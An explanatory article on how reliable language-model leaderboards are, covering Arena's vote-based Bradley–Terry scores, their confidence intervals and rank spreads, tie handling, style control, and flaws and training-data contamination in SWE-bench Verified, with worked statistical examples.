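# How stable are rankings of language models across prompts and judges?

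## How language models are ranked and why a ranking can change

A leaderboard is a table that ranks language models, usually by one number per model. One of the most influential is Arena (arena.ai, earlier Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public website where people compare answers and vote. On 22 November 2026 the text table of Arena (2026) held 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Their order could change with another month of votes, other prompts (the requests that users type), or other voters. How likely that is depends a good deal on how the leaderboard is made, and there are three common ways of making one.

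### Votes, tests and model judges

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor votes for the better answer, and then the names appear. Each comparison is called a battle. A vote counts only if the visitor cast it before seeing the names, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site's founders wrote in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they wanted fresh and varied questions from real users. Arena turns the battles into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength and calculates the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning. With a lead of seven points, Carbon would be expected to win about 51 of 100 battles against Argon, leaving ties aside.

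A static benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of items and checks the answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500, each a real issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before human programmers fixed it, and must write its own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the fix must pass both tests that failed on the old code and tests that already passed, and that the model sees none of them. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. In *SWE-bench Verified*, a table that the evaluation company Vals AI published on 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0% (485 tasks), ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with 96.4% (482) and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2% (481). Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the top scores leave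 so little room for improvement.

Arena-Hard uses a language model instead of human voters. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the 2024 paper behind it, describes software that selected 500 demanding prompts from large collections of real conversations, including Arena's. Every model answers all 500. An LLM judge (a language model that decides which answer is better) then compares each answer with that of a single baseline model. In the original version, the baseline was an early GPT-4 and the judge gave its verdicts on a five-level scale, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*. Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*.

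### Scores, ranks and sampling error

A model's rank can change even when its score doesn't, because rank also depends on the other models' scores. In mid-November 2026 Meta's Muse Wonder was third on Arena with 1,511 points. A week later it had the same score but was fourth, because Gemini 4 Neon had entered above it. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of Arena's results, also shows Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro falling five places, to 29th. The next week's digest shows it back up two places after gaining one point.

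Small movements like these are expected from sampling error. Suppose, as an invented example, that four models attempt the same 100 tasks and later attempt 100 new tasks of the same kind.

| Model | Solved, first 100 tasks | Rank | 95% confidence interval | Solved, 100 new tasks | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 74–90 | 79 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 72–88 | 83 | 1 |
| C | 71 | 3 | 62–80 | 70 | 3 |
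| D | 60 | 4 | 50–70 | 62 | 4 |

A and B swapped places between the two rounds, although no model changed. Sampling error is the gap between a model's score on the tasks chosen and the score it would get over all tasks of that kind. A confidence interval indicates how large that gap may be. It is a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. For a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side, which is 7.5 percentage points for model A. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. Margins shrink in much the same way as votes accumulate. In one of Arena's smaller tables, the margin is ±25 points for a model with 605 votes, ±12 for one with 2,927, and ±6 for one with 14,330.

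On SWE-bench Verified, the same formula gives Claude Opus 5's score a margin of error of about ±1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.8-point gap between first and third place.

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by repeated resampling. A computer draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks come up more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the scores and the ranking, then repeats the procedure many times. The middle 95% of a model's resulting scores serves as its confidence interval. (Arena-Hard used 100 such rounds; Arena now uses a formula, according to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*.) The bootstrap also shows how easily two neighbouring models trade places, which the separate intervals in the table can misrepresent. Suppose A scores 82 and B scores 80. If A solved ten tasks that B missed and B solved eight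 that A missed, B comes out ahead in a little over a quarter of the draws. If A instead solved everything B solved and two more tasks, B never comes out ahead.

Researchers often compare two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, and the two rankings above agree on five and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. It gives the top of the table no special weight. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, so swapping first and second place would lower tau by only about 0.00002. Tau can therefore be close to 1 over a long table even if chance decides which model comes first.

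### What can change while the models stay the same

The choice of prompts can determine how models rank. When Arena counts only battles about software and IT services, the leader's seven-point margin shrinks to one point. The effect is clearer on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Opus 5 leads overall but solved only 90% of the 42 tasks classed as one to four hours of work. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98%. If the benchmark had more long tasks and fewer short ones, another model would probably rank first.

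A model may also get the same question right or wrong depending on the instructions, the layout or the order of the answer options.

A ranking can also change with the judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* compares four LLM judges of that time on the same benchmark. Agreement with Arena's human ranking was 90.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 84.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus and 65.6% with Llama 3 70B. The same judge, whether a person or a model, may also choose differently when comparing the same two answers again, which adds noise.

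Rankings also depend on which models developers choose to enter. Arena lets developers test unreleased variants under codenames, and a variant receives a public score only if its developer releases it and it meets Arena's policy. When a developer tests many variants and publishes the one that scores best, that score partly reflects luck as well as quality.

Some of the instability comes from the ranking method and the software used to run the models. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that four ranking methods could give different rankings when applied to the same crowdsourced results. On coding benchmarks, results also depend on the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. Vals AI ranks GPT-5.5 19th, with 82.6%, in a minimal harness and 37th, with 76.4%, in OpenAI's own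 Codex. When the research group Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Which error bar is the right one

Claude Opus 5 solved four more of the 500 tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. That difference is exact for those tasks in that run, so it needs no error bar. But the tasks are only a sample when the result is used to judge which model fixes Python issues better. Before computing any uncertainty, an evaluator has to specify whether the result should hold for just the tasks in the test or for the wider population they came from.

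Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much a comparison between models depends on what counts as one unit of data. They used published results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They drew 100 questions per subject, each in 100 different wordings, which makes 570,000 answers per model. To compare two models, they divided the average difference in accuracy by its standard error, which is roughly the spread of the differences divided by the square root of the number of units. They varied the unit, which can change the standard error but leaves the average difference the same.

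When each answer is treated as a unit, the error bars almost vanish and each model gets its own rank. The authors consider this valid only for the exact items tested, because it treats 100 wordings of one question as if they were 100 unrelated questions. When the 57 subjects are the units, the error bars allow for a new set of subjects, and the models' possible ranks overlap, so that any of three models could rank fourth. When the 100 wordings are the units, the order is nearly as firm as in the first analysis. The difference might have arisen because there are fewer subjects than wordings, so the authors repeated the analysis with a random 57 wordings and found that the order stayed firm.

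On this test, changing the subjects affects the ranking more than changing the wording of the questions does. But this finding is about averages over many wordings, so it does not show that a leaderboard is reliable if it uses only one wording per question.

Most people who consult a ranking have their own tasks in mind, so they need the error bar for new items, which is nearly always the wider of the two. Even that error bar applies only to the population from which the sample was drawn. An interval computed from SWE-bench Verified may cover further issues from the same 12 Python projects, but it doesn't cover a bank's Java code. Tasks from one project also probably resemble each other, as questions from one MMLU subject do, so a formula that treats the 500 tasks as independent may give too narrow an interval. Arena is better placed to cover new items because new prompts keep arriving with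 the votes. However, visitors may vote as often as they like, and a thousand votes from fifty people carry less information about people in general than a thousand votes from a thousand people.

### Reliability and validity

All of this concerns reliability, which is whether we would get the same order again. Whether the order is the one we care about is a separate question, called validity, and more data of the same kind will not settle it.

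A model's rank can change with the task, as Arena's tables show. In the text ranking of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 stood eighth, 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. In the web-development ranking of the same week, where people vote on working websites, Claude Fable 5.2 (at a slightly different setting) came first with 1,824 points and Carbon fourth with 1,769, a gap well outside both margins of error. 杨 (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Fable 5.2 also led Arena's index for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, while Carbon came fourth and Argon eleventh. More votes would make each ranking more precise but would not reduce the differences between them, so the text ranking would remain a poor guide for choosing a model to build websites.

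The tasks in SWE-bench Verified may not measure what they appear to. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, such as a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Others check for features that the task description leaves out. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or specifics of the problem text, for at least some tasks, which means that these tasks had been in the training data.

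The audit implies that about 82 tasks are flawed, and its reviewers considered these extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Yet in the September scores, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in all, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones unless someone repaired the tests in between. Newer models may be very good at guessing what a hidden test requires, or they may remember the published fixes. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 recalling an unstated requirement from a project's release notes. Either way, the ranking could be perfectly repeatable and still partly reflect how much each model was exposed to the answers.

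### Who acts on rankings

Arena's text table names the leader and also a "daily driver", Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Arena recommends to buyers as close to the best at a tenth of the price. The leader is 46 points ahead, so it would win about 57 of 100 battles between the two, and many buyers will find that a small return for ten times the money.

Developers use the votes before they release a model. LMArena, as the company was then called, wrote that users' preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. *LMArena*, a profile for investors (Zhang, 2025), describes laboratories using such tests to help choose among dozens of internal candidates. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI tracked the skills that SWE-bench Verified was meant to measure. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) judged that billions of dollars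 of investment depended on Arena's scores.

On Polymarket, a prediction market site, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, and the bet pays out according to which company is first on Arena. A market on whether Anthropic would be first at the end of June 2026 had a volume of $1.96 million, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will Microsoft have the top AI model on October 31*. A lead of one point pays the same as a lead of fifty, so confidence intervals don't affect the payout. If two companies are still tied after the other tiebreaks, the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* award first place by alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI.

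## Theory: how votes become Elo and Bradley–Terry scores

Arena has changed its method of calculating scores several times. It launched in May 2023 with Elo, a rating system best known from chess, according to its launch post, *Chatbot Arena*. Elo updates two ratings after every battle. If model A leads model B by *d* points, A's expected result is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

which is 0.5 when the two are level and 0.91 when A leads by 400. A's rating then changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. Beating a stronger model therefore earns more points than beating a weaker one. The constant *K* controls how far a single result moves the ratings.

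The final Elo ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose three models start at 1,000 points, *K* is 32, and each model wins one battle and loses one.

| Order of the battles | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 998.5 | 1,000.7 | 1,000.8 |
| C beats A, B beats C, A beats B | 1,001.5 | 999.2 | 999.3 |

In the top row, A's win over B moves both models by 16 points, to 1,016 and 984. B then beats the higher-rated C and gains 16.7. Finally C, now at 983.3, beats A and gains 17.5. Reversing the order of the same three results moves A from last place to first. The differences are small after three battles, but order also affects ratings computed from real data. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a blog post, reports that Arena showed this by replaying the votes backwards, which shifted the ratings substantially.

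Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but less so for language models, most of which stay the same after release. Arena's team first tried to find a value of *K* that kept ratings steady but still let new models rise quickly. They then replayed the votes in 1,000 random orders. This steadied the scores, but the confidence intervals they took from the replays were too wide.

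Arena announced its move to the Bradley–Terry model on 7 December 2023, in a post also titled *Chatbot Arena*. By then it had more than 130,000 votes. Its team reasoned that, with the full history of battles, they didn't need to update ratings one game at a time. Average ratings and rankings barely changed, so the main gain was in the confidence intervals. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a voting platform for generative models, adopts Bradley–Terry for the same reason, that the order of matches affects Elo ratings too much.

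### The Bradley–Terry fit

If *ξᵢ* is the Bradley–Terry strength of model *i*, the probability that *i* beats *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*ξᵢ* − *ξⱼ*))).

For any proposed set of strengths, multiplying the probabilities of all the observed results gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record. The fitted strengths are the ones that make it as large as possible. In practice, software maximises the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the sum over battles of

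*h* ln *p* + (1 − *h*) ln(1 − *p*),

where *h* is 1 if model *i* won and 0 if it lost. Arena sets *h* to 0.5 for a tie, which counts it as half a win and half a loss. A sum is the same in any order, so the order of battles no longer matters. In the three-battle example, all three models get equal strengths.

The best-fitting strengths make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If there are only two models and A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, the gap between their strengths is ln(60/40), or about 0.405. Adding the same constant to every strength leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so the votes determine only the gaps. A score of 1,500 on one leaderboard therefore doesn't mean the same as 1,500 on another.

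Arena converts strengths to its scale by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adding a constant. The gap of 0.405 then becomes about 70 points.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Direct votes needed for a lead of 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 464,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 |
| 24 | 53.4% | 800 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 185 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 46 |

### How many votes it takes to separate two models

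The last column applies to two closely matched models that meet directly in *n* battles, not counting ties. The standard error of A's win rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 1/(2√*n*) when *p* is near one half. The gap in strength is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Near one half, this gap changes four times as fast as *p*, so its standard error is about 2/√*n*. Multiplying by 173.7 converts this to about 347/√*n* Elo points.

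A seven-point lead equals 1.96 standard errors when *n* is about 9,500 votes. The approximation slightly underestimates the votes needed for wide gaps. It gives 46 for a 100-point lead, which needs about 50.

If the true lead is exactly seven points, the observed lead from 9,500 votes will fall short of the threshold about half the time, because chance lowers it as often as it raises it. Reaching the threshold 80% of the time takes about 19,300 votes.

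### Comparisons through other opponents

Few pairs of models on Arena meet anywhere near that often. If its 9.2 million votes were spread evenly over the 90,951 possible pairs, each pair would have about 100 votes, for a standard error of 35 points. Many pairs never meet. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,374,996 Arena battles among 129 models, in which only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs met.

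Bradley–Terry estimates missing comparisons through shared opponents. If A leads C by 30 points and B leads C by 20, A should lead B by 10. The errors in the two measured leads combine, so with *n* battles in each pairing, the standard error of A's lead over B is 347 × √(2/*n*), or about 491/√*n*. A comparison through one shared opponent gives half as much information as *n* direct battles, but a model has many opponents and the fit uses them all.

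If A and B each have *N* battles against well-matched opponents, the standard error of their gap is about 491/√*N*. Detecting a seven-point gap therefore takes about 19,000 battles per model. A battle against a model 400 points weaker provides about a third as much information as a battle between equals, because the stronger model usually wins.

The margin for a single score based on *N* votes should be about 681/√*N* points. This formula predicts margins of ±28, ±13 and ±6 for the three models in the previous section, whose listed margins are ±25, ±12 and ±6. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it is listed, which implies a margin of about ±22 points at that minimum.

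LMArena published a worked example with its ranking software, using votes released in July 2025. Grok 4 scored 1,093 and OpenAI's o3 scored 1,079, with variances (squared standard errors) of 57.8 and 11.1. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(57.8 + 11.1), or 8.3 points. Grok 4's 14-point lead is therefore only 1.7 standard errors.

Indirect comparison assumes that differences in strength add up. If A leads C by 100 points and C leads B by 100, the rating model predicts that A beats B 76% of the time. When voters' real preferences don't follow that pattern, the prediction is wrong, and collecting more votes on A against C and C against B won't correct it.

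### Bootstrap and sandwich errors

The bootstrap resamples a leaderboard's battles and refits all the strengths each time. The "sandwich" method estimates the error from a single fit. It uses the curvature of the fit, *H*, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the strengths move away from their best values, and *J*, which measures how much the pull on the strengths varies from battle to battle. The variance of the estimates is *H*⁻¹*JH*⁻¹ divided by the number of battles, and the method is named for the *J* between two copies of *H*⁻¹.

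If every battle has a winner and the Bradley–Terry probabilities are correct, *J* equals *H* and the sandwich formula reduces to *H*⁻¹. But if, for example, a fifth of the battles between two evenly matched models are ties, *J* is a fifth smaller than *H*, because a half-win is exactly the expected score and adds nothing to *J*. The standard error is then about 11% smaller than the one computed from *H*⁻¹ alone, and the sandwich formula accounts for this. The formula also remains valid when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but it then gives the error around the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score, which may still mispredict particular pairs.

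*Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 paper by the site's founders, compared the two methods by replaying 213,576 votes. The intervals often looked the same. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples and narrower in large ones. In simulations, the intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should. But the simulated votes were independent and followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the simulations could not show how well the intervals work when real votes violate those assumptions.

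The sandwich method was the paper's choice for deployment, but according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025. Arena then switched to a formula based on the same large-sample theory, which gave very similar intervals to the bootstrap with far less computing.

### What neither method captures

As Arena describes them, both methods treat one person's votes as independent. In January 2024 Arena had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. If each user casts *m* votes and any two have correlation *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 votes per user and a correlation of 0.05 (both invented numbers), the margin of error would be about 40% wider.

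An analyst could account for this by resampling whole users instead of single votes, or by adding up each user's votes before calculating *J*. Outsiders can't do either with the public Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), because the data don't show who cast each vote.

The mix of prompts can also change over time. In late 2023, Arena gave the March version of GPT-4 a score of 1,201 and the June version 1,152. Arena had replaced the March version with the June version on 27 June, so their votes came from different months. The team offered three possible explanations: users or their prompts had changed, the March version had never been compared with the newer models, or people really did prefer it. They then brought the March version back and compared it with the June version. It still performed well after 1,000 new votes, which suggests that timing alone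 did not explain the gap. The original confidence intervals could not have shown this, because they only cover new votes drawn from the same mix.

Since May 2026, Arena's rankings have included votes from ordinary one-model chats that it converts into battles. The prompts in these chats are longer, harder and more often about coding. The extra votes narrow the intervals around the scores, but they also change the mix of prompts that the scores describe.

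A single score per model can't represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. This could happen if the three are good at different things. With equal numbers of battles for each pair, Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More votes would shrink the error bars but wouldn't correct the prediction. The 2024 *Chatbot Arena* paper includes an alternative score that averages the log-odds of winning over chains of opponents. This score is well defined when there are cycles, but it can't describe them because it also gives each model only one number.

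Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the single-strength assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. The factor was 1.26 for models of different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for models from the same laboratory. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details where they differ. If the factor of 1.37 applies to the log-odds, a 24-point lead between two versions gives a win rate of about 54.7%, instead of the 53.4% that Bradley–Terry predicts.

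Correcting this error barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version will beat the old one than to someone reading the overall ranking.

### Ties

Suppose two models each have 100 battles against the same opponent. X wins 40, loses 20 and ties 40. Y wins 62 and loses 38. If a tie counts as half a win, X has a 60% win rate and leads the opponent by 70 points, so it ranks below Y, which leads by 85. If ties are dropped, X has won two thirds of its remaining battles and leads by 120 points, so it ranks above Y.

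Statisticians have other ways to handle ties. The Rao–Kupper model assumes that voters call a tie when the perceived difference falls below some threshold. The Davidson model makes the chance of a tie proportional to √(*πᵢπⱼ*), where *π* is e^*ξ*. In both, evenly matched pairs are more likely to tie.

Ameli and colleagues found that a single tie setting for all language models fitted Arena's data poorly, where 20.4% of battles were ties. They added parameters for each language model so that tie rates could vary. With ten extra parameters per language model, the Rao–Kupper model's error on held-out data fell by more than a third, but with 20 the error returned to its original level, which suggests overfitting.

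They then compared rankings from 30 versions of the Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. Kendall's tau between any two rankings ranged from 0.96 to 1. At 0.96, about 165 of the 8,256 pairs of models change order. The top models' ranks were stable, and most changes were lower down. Allowing for correlations between models' performances affected the order more than the treatment of ties did. All 30 rankings used the same votes, so their agreement doesn't show how much the rankings would change with new votes.

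It's also unclear whether a tie means that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three real-world datasets in which 30–40% of battles were draws. Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions of later results by 1–3%. Draws were more common on very easy questions and on questions with objective answers. Two models that both give the capital of France correctly will probably tie, even if one is better at harder questions.

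### Weighting the battles

Some pairs of models meet much more often than others. Arena weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears, so that each pair counts equally. This would only change the size of the errors if Bradley–Terry were exactly right, but the weights can change the ranking when it is wrong.

If the same cycle has 800 battles between A and B and 100 for each of the other pairs, an unweighted fit ranks A first, 29 points ahead of C and 58 ahead of B, even though C beats A 60% of the time. Weighting the battles so that each pair counts equally makes all three tie.

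Arena says that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often it samples each model. That is reasonable if the goal is a score that counts all pairs equally, but such a score still depends on which models are listed. If a copy of B is added to the cycle and each pair meets 100 times, A wins 160 of its 300 battles, each copy of B wins 150, and C wins 140. A then ranks first and C last, although voters' preferences have not changed. Removing models can change the ranking for the same reason, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena's removals have made its rankings less reliable.

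Weighting also makes the scores noisier, because a few battles from a rarely seen pair can strongly affect them. When Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, the confidence intervals widened and more models tied.

### Style control

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. Arena's style control tries to separate the effect of style from the quality of the content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry fit: the answer's length and the number of headers, bold passages and lists it contains. For each battle, the length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-word difference therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

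The fit estimates a coefficient for each feature along with the models' strengths. If the coefficient for length were 0.3 (an invented value), an answer twice as long as its rival would get a boost of 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.1. That is about 17 points, more than twice the current gap between first and second place. The adjusted score excludes this boost.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B moved up to third. Of the four features, length had by far the largest effect.

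These movements don't prove that the original ranking was wrong. Some longer answers are better because they explain the reasoning, and the adjustment may remove part of that benefit. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly. Whether to adjust for style also depends on how the score will be used. Someone choosing a model for a chat product may want to keep the effect of style, since customers will respond to it too, while someone who mainly cares about accuracy may want to remove as much of it as possible.

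### Arena's current method

Arena publishes its calculation as a software package, Arena-Rank, which can add features such as style to the weighted fit. The features used vary between leaderboards. In August 2025 Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry model the default for search because style had different effects there.

Arena applies several filters to the votes before fitting the scores. In July 2025, it limited how often a very common prompt could count, which removed about 10% of votes. Another filter removed battles in which users tried to find out which model they were talking to, less than 4% of the total. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

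The battles from ordinary chats needed further corrections. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena added a feature for each bias on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. These battles also contain no ties, because Arena discards a battle when the user skips the vote. Other things being equal, that makes the gaps between models look wider than they would if ties counted as half-wins.

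## Theory: how uncertain scores become uncertain ranks

A model's true rank is one plus the number of models with a higher true score, so it depends on every score on the leaderboard and changes in whole steps. In IT之家's table for the week of 16–22 November 2026, three more points would move Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to a tie for sixth, while Gemini 4 Carbon could lose six points and stay first. A score's error bar shows how far that score might move, but not how many other models it would pass or how far their scores might move.

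The order of two models depends on the gap between their scores, which has its own margin of error. Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by seven points, with margins of ±10 and ±5 on the two scores. If the errors are independent, the margin on the gap is √(10² + 5²), or about ±11 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that rank intervals derived from separate score intervals can be too wide or too narrow, depending on the true scores. They recommend computing rank intervals from the gaps instead.

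### Arena's rank spread

Arena does derive its rank intervals from separate score intervals. Next to each model's place it prints a "rank spread", which it calculates from the 95% confidence intervals of all the scores:

- best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower end is above this model's upper end
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

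The best rank assumes that the model's true score is at the top of its interval and everyone else's is at the bottom. The worst rank assumes the reverse. (Arena's written formula for the worst rank would also count the model itself, but its published spreads do not.)

The table below applies the formula to IT之家's figures, which include the margins. In a few rows, these figures differ from Arena's page by one point or one rank. The last column comes from Arena's table for the previous week.

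| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread, 16–22 November | Published spread, previous week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ±10 | 1,517–1,537 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ±5 | 1,515–1,525 | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,513 ±9 | 1,504–1,522 | 1–10 or lower | not yet listed |
| Muse Wonder | 1,511 ±6 | 1,505–1,517 | 1–9 | 1–8 |

No model's interval lies wholly above Carbon's, so Carbon's best possible rank is 1. Only Argon and Neon have upper ends above Carbon's lower end of 1,517, so its worst possible rank is 3. Neon is listed third, but its interval overlaps with those of all nine other models in the top ten, so it could rank anywhere from first to tenth or lower. Neon's score on Arena's page was 1,518 on 18 November and had fallen to 1,513 by the end of the week.

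Muse Wonder had the same score and margin in both weeks, but its rank spread grew because Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 joined the table with wide intervals that overlap its own. The calculated spreads can be off by a place because the scores are rounded. For Muse Wonder in the previous week, the calculation gives 1–7, while Arena printed 1–8.

Requiring the intervals not to overlap is a strict test for a single pair of models. If two scores have equal margins, their intervals separate only when the gap exceeds twice the margin, which is 2.77 standard errors of the gap, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% test. This test would wrongly separate two equally good models about 0.6% of the time. But the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of rivals. If 50 models were equally good and equally well measured, about 13% of them would have a spread that wrongly separates them from at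 least one of the others. The error rate of Arena's spread therefore depends on how many close rivals a model has. The spread is conservative when there are few and too narrow when there are many.

### Testing every pair

A stricter method tests each pair of models directly and corrects for the number of tests. Neuhof and Benjamini use it in both of their 2026 papers. For every pair, they calculate a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a lead at least this large if the two models were equally good. They then count the leads that pass the corrected test:

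- best rank = 1 + the number of models that are significantly better
- worst rank = the total number of models − the number that are significantly worse.

(Their papers number ranks from the bottom. Here 1 is the best.)

On a static benchmark, the test can compare two models question by question, so it can separate models whose score intervals overlap.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Carbon has 426 rivals, so if we allow its worst rank to be wrong 2.5% of the time, each p-value has to be below 0.025/426, or about 0.00006. That requires a lead of 3.85 standard errors. Holm's correction is less strict after the first test. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.025/426, the second with 0.025/425 and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large.

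If we treat the errors as independent, Carbon's lead in the November table passes even the strictest threshold against 421 of its rivals. The other five rivals have scores closer to Carbon's.

| Rival | Carbon's lead | Lead in standard errors | p-value | Holm threshold | Significantly worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 3.53 | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 24 | 3.50 | 0.0002 | 0.0063 | yes |
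| Muse Wonder | 16 | 2.69 | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | yes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 14 | 2.04 | 0.021 | 0.0125 | no |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | 1.23 | 0.11 | not reached | no |

Carbon is significantly better than 424 models, so its worst rank is 427 − 424 = 3. Holm's interval is 1–3, the same as Arena's. With Bonferroni's correction, Carbon would not have been significantly better than any of the five rivals, and its interval would have been 1–6.

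Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, compared Arena's rank intervals with Holm's on a public set of about 140,000 Arena battles, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles each. The two intervals were the same for 23 models, including the entire top ten. Under both methods, o3, which was listed second, could have ranked anywhere from second to seventh. Holm's intervals were wider for 21 models and narrower for one. For Claude Sonnet 4, listed 32nd, Arena's interval was 27–32 and Holm's was 25–35.

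### One model or all of them

Holm's intervals, as calculated above, have marginal coverage, meaning that each contains its model's true rank at least 95% of the time. This is enough for a developer who cares about one model's rank and chose that model in advance, but not for someone who reads the whole table, because about one interval in twenty may be wrong.

Marginal intervals can disagree about the same two models. Claude Opus 5.5 counts as significantly worse than Carbon in Carbon's interval, but not in its own. The interval for Opus 5.5 comes from a separate set of 426 tests, in which Carbon's lead has one of the smallest p-values and so must pass the strictest threshold, 0.00006. Its p-value is 0.0002, so it fails. No other model's lead passes either, so the best rank for Opus 5.5 is 1, although Arena's formula gives 3. Each interval is valid on its own, but a reader can't combine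 them into a single ranking.

Simultaneous coverage means all the intervals are correct together at least 95% of the time. Neuhof and Benjamini get it by applying Holm's correction to every pair of models in both directions at once, which makes 181,902 tests for 427 models. At most one direction of each pair can be significant, so at least half of the tests always remain in the correction, and the threshold never falls below about 4.9 standard errors. The other nine models in the top ten are all closer to Carbon than that. Assuming the models below tenth place kept their margins from the week before, Carbon's interval grows from 1–3 to 1–10.

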